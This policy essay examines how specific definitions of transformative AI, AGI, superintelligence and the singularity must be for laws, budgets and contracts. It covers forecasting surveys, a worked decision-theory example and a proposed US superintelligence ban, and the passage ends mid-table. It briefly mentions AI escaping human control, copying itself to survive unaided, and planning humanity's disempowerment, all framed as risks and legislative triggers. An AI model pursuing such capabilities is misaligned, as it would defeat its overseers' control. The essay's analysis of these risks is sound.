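# How specific must a description of transformative AI be to guide policy and advocacy?

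## What do "singularity" and "transformative AI" say, and what do they leave open?

The *technological singularity*, *transformative AI*, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and *superintelligence* are names for a future stage of artificial intelligence that many researchers, company leaders and officials expect to change society profoundly. Both people who hope for this stage and people who fear it cite it when they argue for a law, a research budget or a campaign. Roughly, AGI means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all of them. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever its design. The singularity is a period in which machine intelligence speeds up change so much that ordinary prediction fails.

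A statistician, a novelist, a philosopher and a grant-maker did most to shape these ideas, each for his own purposes. None was drafting a statute or planning an economy. Whether a policy can be based on their descriptions depends on how much those descriptions specify.

### From Good to Karnofsky

The idea of a machine that designs its own successors goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human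 intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. The argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be, how soon it would arrive, and how much new hardware it would need, and later writers have spent decades trying to answer these questions.

"Singularity" has a separate origin. The mathematician Vernor Vinge lists a January 1983 piece in *Omni* magazine as his first use of the idea in print. He developed it more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. That paper traces the word to John von Neumann, who, as Stanislaw Ulam recalled, had spoken of accelerating progress as the approach to a singularity in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind,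 whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He described its arrival as a point where "our models must be discarded". It could come, he wrote, through computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do the same, interfaces that join people closely to machines, or biological improvement of the brain. A law that covered only AI would not cover at least the last of these. Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he gave no test for whether it had happened.

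The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to establish the term "superintelligence". His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom, and leaves open how anyone would build it. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) criticised a similar definition in Bostrom's later work, pointing out that Bostrom himself concedes it is vague. The term also leaves open how fast the change would happen and how many powers would emerge from it. Bostrom allowed for both an abrupt transition, with radical superintelligence arriving weeks or hours after a program starts to improve itself, and a gradual one with several centres of power. A government would have to rely on existing preparations in the abrupt case but could bargain in the gradual one.

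No single person or organization defined AGI, and there is no agreed test for it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' own wordings. OpenAI's charter refers to autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", Google requires only that AI be as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes the common view as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. None of the three wordings specifies whether to compare AI with the best human performer at each task, an average one, or someone picked at random.

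"Transformative AI" came from a funder. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), needed a term for the kind of AI that would justify making its risks a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first gave the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He then added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

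- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

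Karnofsky called this "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. One reason is that the descriptions of scientific work and of jobs concern what a system *can* do, so a machine that never left the laboratory could meet the detailed definition without changing society. He also wanted the term to include AI that lacked many human abilities, provided its effects were large enough. That breadth was an advantage for choosing what a foundation should study.

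### Three claims under one word

By 2007 people were using "singularity" in so many ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, tried to sort them. He described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (Yudkowsky 2007).

*Accelerating change*, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the fact that people expect about as much change as they have lived through, even though each advance in technology speeds up the next. The strong form of this view is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

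Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that technology will soon improve on human brains, which have produced all progress so far, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong form rests on a comparison with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. You would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. On this argument, the future is "absolutely unpredictable" once such minds exist.

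The *intelligence explosion* is Good's argument that better minds build better minds, and Yudkowsky lists himself among its advocates. In the strong form, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to *k* others, then 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements result from the first one. When *k* is 0.9, the total is ten and the process dies out, but when *k* is 1.1, the process continues until it reaches a physical limit.

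Yudkowsky's main finding was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon, which holds that the future after that point is unpredictable, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then have left the old curve. The word also has meanings beyond these three. Yudkowsky mentions an older definition as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* ties the term to the creation of AGI. Bostrom complained in *Superintelligence* that the word had been "used confusedly in many disparate senses".

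These differences affect what a government should do. Suppose an adviser tells a minister that the singularity is coming within decades and the country must prepare. If the adviser means smooth acceleration, the minister can schedule pension reform or retraining to match the expected pace of change. If the adviser means an intelligence explosion, a schedule is of little use once it has begun. Any restraint has to be in place beforehand, and it matters very much who starts the explosion. The minister would also want to know which kind to expect. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes one that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs new chip production as well. New factories take years to build, so a government that controls them can slow the third kind much more easily than the first.

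The strong event horizon causes a deeper difficulty, because it leaves no way to derive a policy goal for society after the singularity. To prefer policy A to policy B for the sake of that society, one has to believe that A makes some good outcome there more likely than B does. If that society is absolutely unpredictable, nobody has grounds for that belief, and only the policies' effects before the singularity can decide between them. People may still wish for a free or prosperous society afterward, but the wish gives them no reason to pick one policy over another.

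Hardly anyone holds strictly that nothing after the singularity can be predicted, and Vinge did not. In the same paper he predicted minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech. If people could "tailor" the event, he wanted humans to be their own successors and those who chose to stay as they were to be treated kindly. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a poor player who cannot foresee Deep Blue's next move can still safely bet that Deep Blue will win. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea with him on a mailing list, and one of the questions was whether humans could understand posthumans at all. It seems more likely that some features of a later society can be forecast and others cannot, and a policy needs forecasts only of the features it aims to affect.

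Vinge also thought the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, stable minds joined by narrow channels of communication. Even in his most benign scenario, a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, until it may feel little kinship with the person it once was. This concern is harder to answer, because someone could foresee such a society in detail and still not know whether to want it.

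In writing about the singularity, Vinge also argued that advances in automation confer such an advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets them first. This is a claim about competition between states and firms, and is not part of any definition of the singularity. But the two often appear together, and a reader who accepts "singularity" as a description can easily adopt Vinge's fatalism about bans too.

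### How large a change is "transformative"?

"Transformative AI" carries fewer of these associations, but people disagree widely about how large a change it describes. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it. They thought it meant the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which is usually something much smaller. To show the scale he had in mind, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

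Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, examined four earlier definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. They tried to make the term clearer by dividing it into levels. Every level involves *practically irreversible* change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would probably cause a catastrophic number of deaths. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is.

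| Level | Change | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Drone swarms; mass surveillance |
| Transformative | Irreversible, across most important parts of life | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Machines that people operate through ordinary language |
| Radically transformative | As above, and large enough to change measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant work |

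Under this scheme, existing techniques could already bring about the narrow kind of transformative AI if used widely enough, which matters to anyone waiting for human-level AI before acting. But the scheme also adds a new confusion. Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call *radically* transformative, so the unqualified term is stronger in his usage than in theirs. Fletcher and Khan report another definition from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer then hires it without knowing it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Mann's definition is about ability, whereas Karnofsky's basic definition is about effects.

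The borders between levels are not firm either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede that surveillance might entrench authoritarian rule and so have effects far beyond policing. Whether it does depends largely on politics. They also warn that radical change could come without lesser changes first to signal it. The levels measure only the size of a change, so software able to plan a whole economy centrally, one of their own cases, would sit at the same level whether it turned out very well or very badly.

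In the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas counted 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, which fall into four families. The first describes the form of the AI and includes "AGI" and "superintelligence", which are familiar terms, but researchers do not agree on how to measure them. The second describes routes to advanced AI, such as whole-brain emulation, and its terms go out of date if research takes a different route. "Transformative AI" belongs to the third, which describes effects on society. These terms allow comparison with history, but officials may be able to apply them only after a system has spread through the economy. The fourth describes critical capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself and survive without help. These terms come closest to what people fear, though nobody can be sure that a list of dangerous abilities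 is complete.

The problem of hindsight arises partly because a capability can exist long before it changes society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and staff checked, separates three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when firms and the public put it to use; and when society measurably changes. In American manufacturing, two to four decades passed between the first electric plants and gains in productivity across the sector. AI may spread much faster, but a researcher who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on jobs before 2045 can still both be right. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task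 was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Wording does not explain all the disagreement, however, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with the same training and data, working in the same organisations, still reach very different conclusions.

### Vague, ambiguous, underspecified

Critics of these terms tend to call all of them "vague", and that runs together three faults with different cures.

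A term is *vague* if its meaning does not settle some borderline cases. "Greatly exceeds human ability" is vague because its meaning does not settle whether it applies to a system that beats every living mathematician but manages a small office badly. The way to fix this is to draw a line somewhere and defend it.

A word is *ambiguous* if it has two or more distinct meanings. In "The singularity will come by 2045," the word "singularity" is ambiguous because it could mean fast progress, a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, or a self-improving machine. The speaker has to say which meaning they intend, because setting a precise threshold would not resolve the ambiguity.

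A description is *underspecified* if it omits features that matter to the decision, even if every word in it is clear. For example, "AI will multiply world output tenfold within twenty years" is underspecified for a finance minister because it leaves open who will own the output, whether people will still earn wages, and what there will be to tax. Drawing sharper boundaries for its terms, choosing among their meanings, or giving a more precise growth figure would not supply this information. Whether a description is underspecified also depends on the decision, so an engineer planning power stations might find the same sentence nearly sufficient.

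None of these faults makes a word useless. The Institute for Law & AI review observes that "the environment" and "energy" also have disputed borders, yet environmental policy is not meaningless. The comparison holds for setting up a ministry of the environment, which doesn't require a definition of the environment. But before the ministry can fine a factory for harming "the environment", it needs rules on what the factory may discharge.

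### The trigger and the target society

A policy about advanced AI can describe both its *trigger* and its *target society* well or badly. The trigger is the system, capability or event at which a rule, contract or plan starts to apply. The target society is the one the policy is meant to bring about or move towards. A statute that defines superintelligence in order to forbid it describes a trigger. A party that wants everyone to own a share of the machines describes part of a target society. William MacAskill also describes part of one with "viatopia", his word for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future without having chosen its final form.

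People can agree on a test for dangerous AI without agreeing on what kind of society they want, and the reverse is also possible. Two legislators may accept exactly the same test while one hopes to preserve the present economy and the other hopes to replace it. Legislators who share a picture of a good society may still disagree about whether AI should need a licence when it reaches the level of a skilled programmer or only when it is far above it.

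Nearly all the terms in circulation describe what triggers the change rather than the society that follows. "AGI" and "superintelligence" describe machines, and "singularity" describes an event. Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects on society, but the definition gives only the size of the effect. A forecast of "a change as large as the industrial revolution" would have been true of both Victorian Britain and the Soviet Union, which industrialised under very different governments and economies. The Institute for Law & AI review mostly leaves out terms for AI that people consider desirable, such as "friendly", "trustworthy" and "human-centered". Most of those also describe a good machine rather than the government, economy or social life around it.

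Triggers and descriptions of a target society also tend to have different faults. Vagueness damages a trigger most, because a trigger has to sort cases. A company, for example, needs to know whether its next model falls under the rule. A description of a target society has to guide choices among institutions, and its more common fault is omission. People who want a world government and people who want none can both endorse "a flourishing future with superintelligence" because it leaves out whether there would be one. If Vinge was right that prediction fails beyond the singularity, nobody could plan for the society that follows, but a government could still write a rule about the machines that come before it.

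## When does a more exact description change what should be done first?

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, lists several futures that would all count as transformative AI, even if no machine ever matched people at every task. AI might automate so many tasks that mass unemployment follows. It might make energy so cheap that scarcity and poverty end. A totalitarian state might use it to defeat its rivals and stay in power indefinitely, or someone might use it to design a virus that kills nearly everybody. A government preparing for "transformative AI" has a limited budget and staff, and mass unemployment calls for different first steps than an engineered virus does.

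What should be done first also depends on when transformative AI will arrive. Convergence Analysis argues that there is plenty of time for research if it is a century away, but that the world may need drastic action at once if it is two years away. So an official deciding what to do first will want a more exact description than the term provides. But detail takes time and money to get, and much of it would not change the decision, so decision theory can help by identifying which details would.

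### What a distinction is worth

For the purpose of a decision, information is worth having only if some possible answer would change what the decision-maker does. A traveller who will pack a coat whatever the forecast gains nothing by looking it up. The *expected value of information* turns this into a number. Write *p(s)* for the probability of a future *s*, and *u(a, s)* for how well policy *a* turns out in it. Someone who has to choose now can expect at best

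max over *a* of Σ *p(s)* · *u(a, s)*.

Someone who will first learn an answer *m* can pick a different policy for each answer, and can expect

Σ *p(m)* · [max over *a* of Σ *p(s | m)* · *u(a, s)*].

The second figure minus the first is the expected value of the information. This value is never negative if getting the answer takes no time or resources and whoever chooses the policy is free to ignore it. It is zero when the same policy is best whatever the answer is.

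In an invented example, a government can fund one of three programmes. It considers three futures equally likely, and each counts as transformative AI. Automation is slow in the first future and very fast in the second, and in the third a single group gains control of the technology. The numbers are units of benefit.

| Programme | Slow automation | Very fast automation | Control by one group | Average |
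|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining workers | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Emergency powers to halt AI systems | 0 | 10 | 4 | 4.67 |
| General monitoring capacity | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.33 |

Without further detail, the government should fund monitoring, which has the highest average score, 6.33. Now suppose it can find out only whether change will be slow. If change will be slow, it funds retraining and scores 10. If not, the two remaining futures are equally likely, and it chooses halt powers, which average 7 against 6.5 for monitoring. All three futures are equally likely at the outset, so the government can expect (10 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 8. If it could learn exactly which future was coming, it would score 10, 10 or 7, an average of 9. Full detail therefore raises the expected score by 2.67 points, and knowing only whether change will be slow raises it by 1.67.

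Asking only whether one group will gain control can be worth much less. If the answer is yes, monitoring is best. If it is no, monitoring and retraining each average 6 over the other two futures. The government can therefore do no better than fund monitoring either way, so the answer is worth nothing. But once the government knows that change will not be slow, the same answer is worth 1.5 points, because it determines whether halt powers or monitoring is the better choice. The government therefore has no reason to investigate control by one group first just because it may seem the gravest of the three futures.

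The value of the advice depends heavily on the adviser's reliability. An adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time about whether change will be slow raises the expected result from 6.33 to only 6.73. If the adviser is right less than about 71 per cent of the time, the advice has no value, because monitoring is the best choice whatever the adviser reports.

The example is simplified, because real governments can split their money and nobody knows the true payoffs. But we can still use it to sort details by whether they affect the choice. A hundred-page scenario of life in 2040 could be useless for this choice if it didn't specify how fast the change came.

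### How much the wording moves the dates

If speed is the most important distinction, evidence about speed is worth seeking first. Much of that evidence comes from asking experts, and their answers depend a great deal on exactly which event they are asked to put a date on.

The clearest demonstration is a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' averaged forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. They asked one group of 1,714 about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", reached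 when the same holds for every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what would be adopted, and to ignore work such as jury service in which being human is an advantage in itself. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves to produce the forecasts.

A gap of 69 years is strange because an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), an earlier survey with 352 respondents, also found much later dates for full automation, with a 50% chance only after 122 years. The gap was therefore not an accident of one year's sample.

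Grace and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. The two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, which may have brought difficulties to mind. Some may also have answered about adoption despite being told not to. A second effect is easier to isolate because it concerns a single milestone. Respondents put even odds of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years ahead when they were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years ahead when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

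How much the description matters depends on the decision. An education ministry that plans around the midpoint forecast would act very differently on 2047, the date for tasks, than on 2116, the date for occupations. A child who starts school in 2026 will be in their mid-twenties in 2047 and over ninety in 2116. A ministry considering emergency powers should care more about the earliest plausible date, and those dates are only ten years apart. The forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

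A more recent panel used a much tighter description. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records at predicting events. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reported their forecasts for a version of AGI with these conditions:

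- The system is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a date of 2047.

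A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the condition that the milestone arrives this century. Multiplying 80 per cent by one half gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, though this figure is rough because the two medians come from separate questions. The superforecasters' date of 2047 does not confirm the same date in the earlier survey, because that survey covered physical work, required machines to be cheaper than people, and did not attach this condition to its date. The institute's own description is not wholly consistent, since a footnote to the same article describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the *vast majority* of non-physical work tasks.

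In 2025 the institute had more serious trouble with a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030, but its report presented those shares as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out this error. The two figures can differ widely, because a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected only 60 per cent of the panel to choose "moderate", would answer 60 per cent. The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

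There is some evidence that how people define AGI affects the policies they recommend as well as when they expect it to arrive. Sarma and colleagues describe war games from 2024 in which players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. This result does not separate the two effects, but players who define AGI differently will often also expect it at different times.

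Dates also provide only part of the information a decision needs. In the example above, they would help estimate the probabilities of the three futures, but not how well retraining or halt powers would work. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about forecasts in general. Telling an official that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening gives little idea whether any particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters how the outlook would differ under different investment plans or diplomatic strategies.

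### Measures that help in several futures

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, thinks governments should mostly avoid betting on one description. His essay *How I Approach AI Policy*, on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from the fact that people mean radically different things by "artificial intelligence", from very good versions of today's language models to systems that could do all human cognitive work. Ball guesses that systems that could do all this work will first appear between 2029 and 2035, but he would not be surprised if they came much later.

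Ball gives several reasons for restraint. He argues that a law affecting millions of people needs stronger grounds than a private bet. In an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he would bet on his view of the future in financial markets, but that being 60 or 70 per cent confident was not enough to build policy on. He also argues that regulation tends to be path dependent, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. A premature rule might even bring about the outcome it was supposed to prevent. For instance, if rules written against rogue AI severely restricted open-source developers, they could leave power with a few large companies, which Ball also fears.

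Ball's best example concerns how future systems will learn new skills on the job. They might do it by keeping an enormous amount of text available at once, or by adjusting their own internal parameters as they work. Ball thinks the first would need much the same governance as today's models, while the second would need something quite different. A system that keeps changing itself may behave differently in June than it did when regulators tested it in January. The word "AGI" covers both kinds of system, so specifying how the system learns would change the policy.

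Ball also changed his own position after learning a detail of this kind. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models, partly because he thought models were still poor at reflecting on a problem and catching their own mistakes. He publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. A few weeks after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, he decided that models had improved at this. A year later he supported SB 53, the bill's successor. The new evidence about AI was only part of the reason. SB 53 was milder, and Ball says that talking with SB 1047's supporters also influenced him.

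Meanwhile, Ball favours measures that would help in many futures. These include requiring companies to publish how they test for dangerous abilities, researching how models work internally, monitoring how people use them, and checking the identity of customers who buy large amounts of computing power. He argues that all of these would be useful even if AI never became more than a very good chatbot. He also accepts early action against a threat that is already well defined, such as replacing existing encryption before the arrival of quantum computers that could break it. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin adds biosecurity and cybersecurity to Ball's exceptions.

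Critics called the Action Plan a "no regrets" document that avoided hard trade-offs, and Ball replied that no regrets was exactly the right posture. The phrase is too strong. In the invented example, a government that chose monitoring would have some regret in both the slow and the fast future, because monitoring falls four points short of the best programme in each. But retraining can fall short by eight points and halt powers by ten. Monitoring also has the best worst case, so a government could justify choosing it without putting probabilities on the three futures.

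If the fast future and the single-group future are kept equally likely and only the probability of slow change varies, monitoring remains the best choice from about 8 per cent to about 56 per cent. The government should therefore fund the same programme even if its advisers disagree over whether slow change has a 15 or a 50 per cent chance.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. That means hiring experts, building secure testing facilities, and obtaining legal powers and access to information. All this takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also wants policies that keep options open and work across as many timelines as possible.

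Ball would probably resist part of this programme because he worries that teachers' unions, actors and therapists who feel threatened by AI could use a central regulator, created for catastrophic risks, to protect their jobs instead. He prefers private auditors that the government charters and checks. Suppose he is right, and capture by such groups lowers monitoring's score by two points in every future. Monitoring's average would then drop from 6.33 to 4.33, below the 4.67 for halt powers. The most useful question to answer first would be about the agency's design, and a better definition of transformative AI would not help answer it.

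### Speeding up or slowing down

Some decisions have no good all-round option like monitoring, and knowing whether change will be slow matters more for them. Without monitoring in the table, retraining and halt powers have similar expected results, at 4.33 and 4.67. Knowing whether change will be slow still raises the expected result to 8, a gain of 3.33 points, which is twice the gain with monitoring available. Distinguishing between the other two futures adds nothing, because halt powers beat retraining in both.

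The pace of AI development looks like a choice of this kind. A country can fund retraining and safety research at the same time, but it cannot train its most powerful models both sooner and later. A moderate pace is not a reliable hedge, because it may be too slow to keep the lead if the main danger is that a hostile state builds such models first, and too fast for safety research to keep up if the main danger is that people lose control of them.

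The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed also broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Ball, too, conceded to Wiblin that a time will come when the question is "more safety or more acceleration", but said it has not come yet because safety work is still so primitive.

People deciding whether to ask for a pause need to specify how large a risk they have in mind. Saying that "advanced AI might escape human control" is not enough, because that fits both a 10 per cent risk and a 99 per cent risk. Ball does not share all of Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he accepts that someone who held them with the same confidence should want a global pause. Wiblin puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control at around 10 per cent. He argues that at that level, research into models' inner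 workings, transparency rules and automated monitoring could do a lot of good without a world government. At 99 per cent, a long pause would be almost the only thing worth discussing.

Waiting for better information has consequences too, because companies keep developing AI at whatever speed suits them. Wiblin pressed Ball on this, arguing that a government that waits for the last moment may miss it, while one that acts a little early can see how its rules work and correct them. He added that the situation may never become stable enough to offer a perfect moment. A reader of Ball's essay pointed out that Ball himself expects the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so by the time officials know which policy is wise, they may no longer be able to pass it.

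Whether to wait therefore depends on how much the government would lose by waiting. In the original example, waiting to learn whether change will be slow makes sense only if the delay loses less than 1.67 points. The government can often do better by funding monitoring immediately and using what it learns to decide about the rest, but only if the later options stay open. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation might stop being sufficient if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were already appearing. William MacAskill objects more generally that solving problems one by one leaves people with no view of where they are trying to go. A decision about speed seems especially hard to make without such a view.

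### Whom to rely on when experts disagree

Policymakers usually ask AI experts about AI, but those experts disagree about whether AI will be transformative at all. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide them into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and argue that the dispute is less about the technology than it seems. Much of it depends on whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead it is reasonable to predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. The third is largely a question about history, so someone could know everything about how current models work and still have no special authority on it.

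Fisher and Severini think outsiders have good reason to defer to technical experts on some questions, such as whether computing power will run short or whether present methods will keep improving as models grow. For other questions, they want a wider idea of expertise. They also point out a danger in deferring to people who think transformation is inevitable, because anyone who believes that has a strong reason to race to be first, and the race then makes the prediction look better founded than it was.

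Choosing one trusted expert would not remove the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first paper from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Discussion may not help much either. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

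Track records offer only limited guidance. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, who may have no particular skill at forecasting. Skilled forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the panel's survey of late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI's benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. In spring 2026 it asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. Experts and superforecasters gave medians of about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes. In each case, forecasters underestimated how much AI's test results would improve over a period of months. This is a reason to distrust slow forecasts of what AI will be able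 to do, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals or tax offices will change.

It seems sensible to give different parts of the question to different people. AI researchers can report what the systems do now and what limits them. Economists and historians know more about how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology. Voters and their representatives should decide how much risk a country accepts for faster growth, a question on which neither group of experts has special standing.

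On whether AI will be transformative, the panel's average view falls between the two camps. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with earlier technologies'. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance to an impact like electricity's and another 35 per cent in total to a larger one, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. Superforecasters' answers were very similar. The larger category is roughly what Karnofsky meant by "transformative". A chance of about one in three is far too high to ignore, but it doesn't justify a plan that makes sense only if the transformation happens. Winter and Bullock say most of their preparations would be redundant if progress stalled, so their case depends on this probability more than Ball's does.

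Averages of this kind can hide a split. Suppose half of a government's advisers are certain that change will be slow and recommend retraining, while the other half are certain that it will not be slow and recommend halt powers. An official who gives each camp even odds should fund monitoring, which nobody recommended, and can expect 6.25 points from it. Learning which camp was right would raise that to 8.5. So before spending the money, the official has good reason to ask each adviser what result would change their mind, as Ball did before o1 appeared. Sarma and colleagues suggest two results that should make people who expect slow progress reconsider: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

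## What happens when a law or contract rests on a broad term?

If a law makes it a crime to build a certain kind of AI, a jury has to decide whether a particular system falls under the ban. Two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create such a crime for "artificial superintelligence". A contract that changes when one company reaches AGI, like the one Microsoft and OpenAI had for years, also requires a yes or no answer. A government setting its budget doesn't need one, because it can divide the money among several possibilities for what transformative AI will look like.

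The bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies would need the department's permission to build or sell advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

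### Four wordings in three weeks

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, and their description of what it would ban changed in between. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, included AI that only equals people. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred only to systems that surpass people. The later announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also covered only AI that surpasses people. The text of the bill does the same, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

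| Version | Compared with people, the AI | Or it has the power to |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | can "match or exceed" them "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified" to do so | plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | surpasses human intelligence | overthrow human governments |
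| Announcement, 23 September | "exceeds" them "across most domains" | destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |
| Bill text, as reported by Stan | beats them in most domains or tasks | plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

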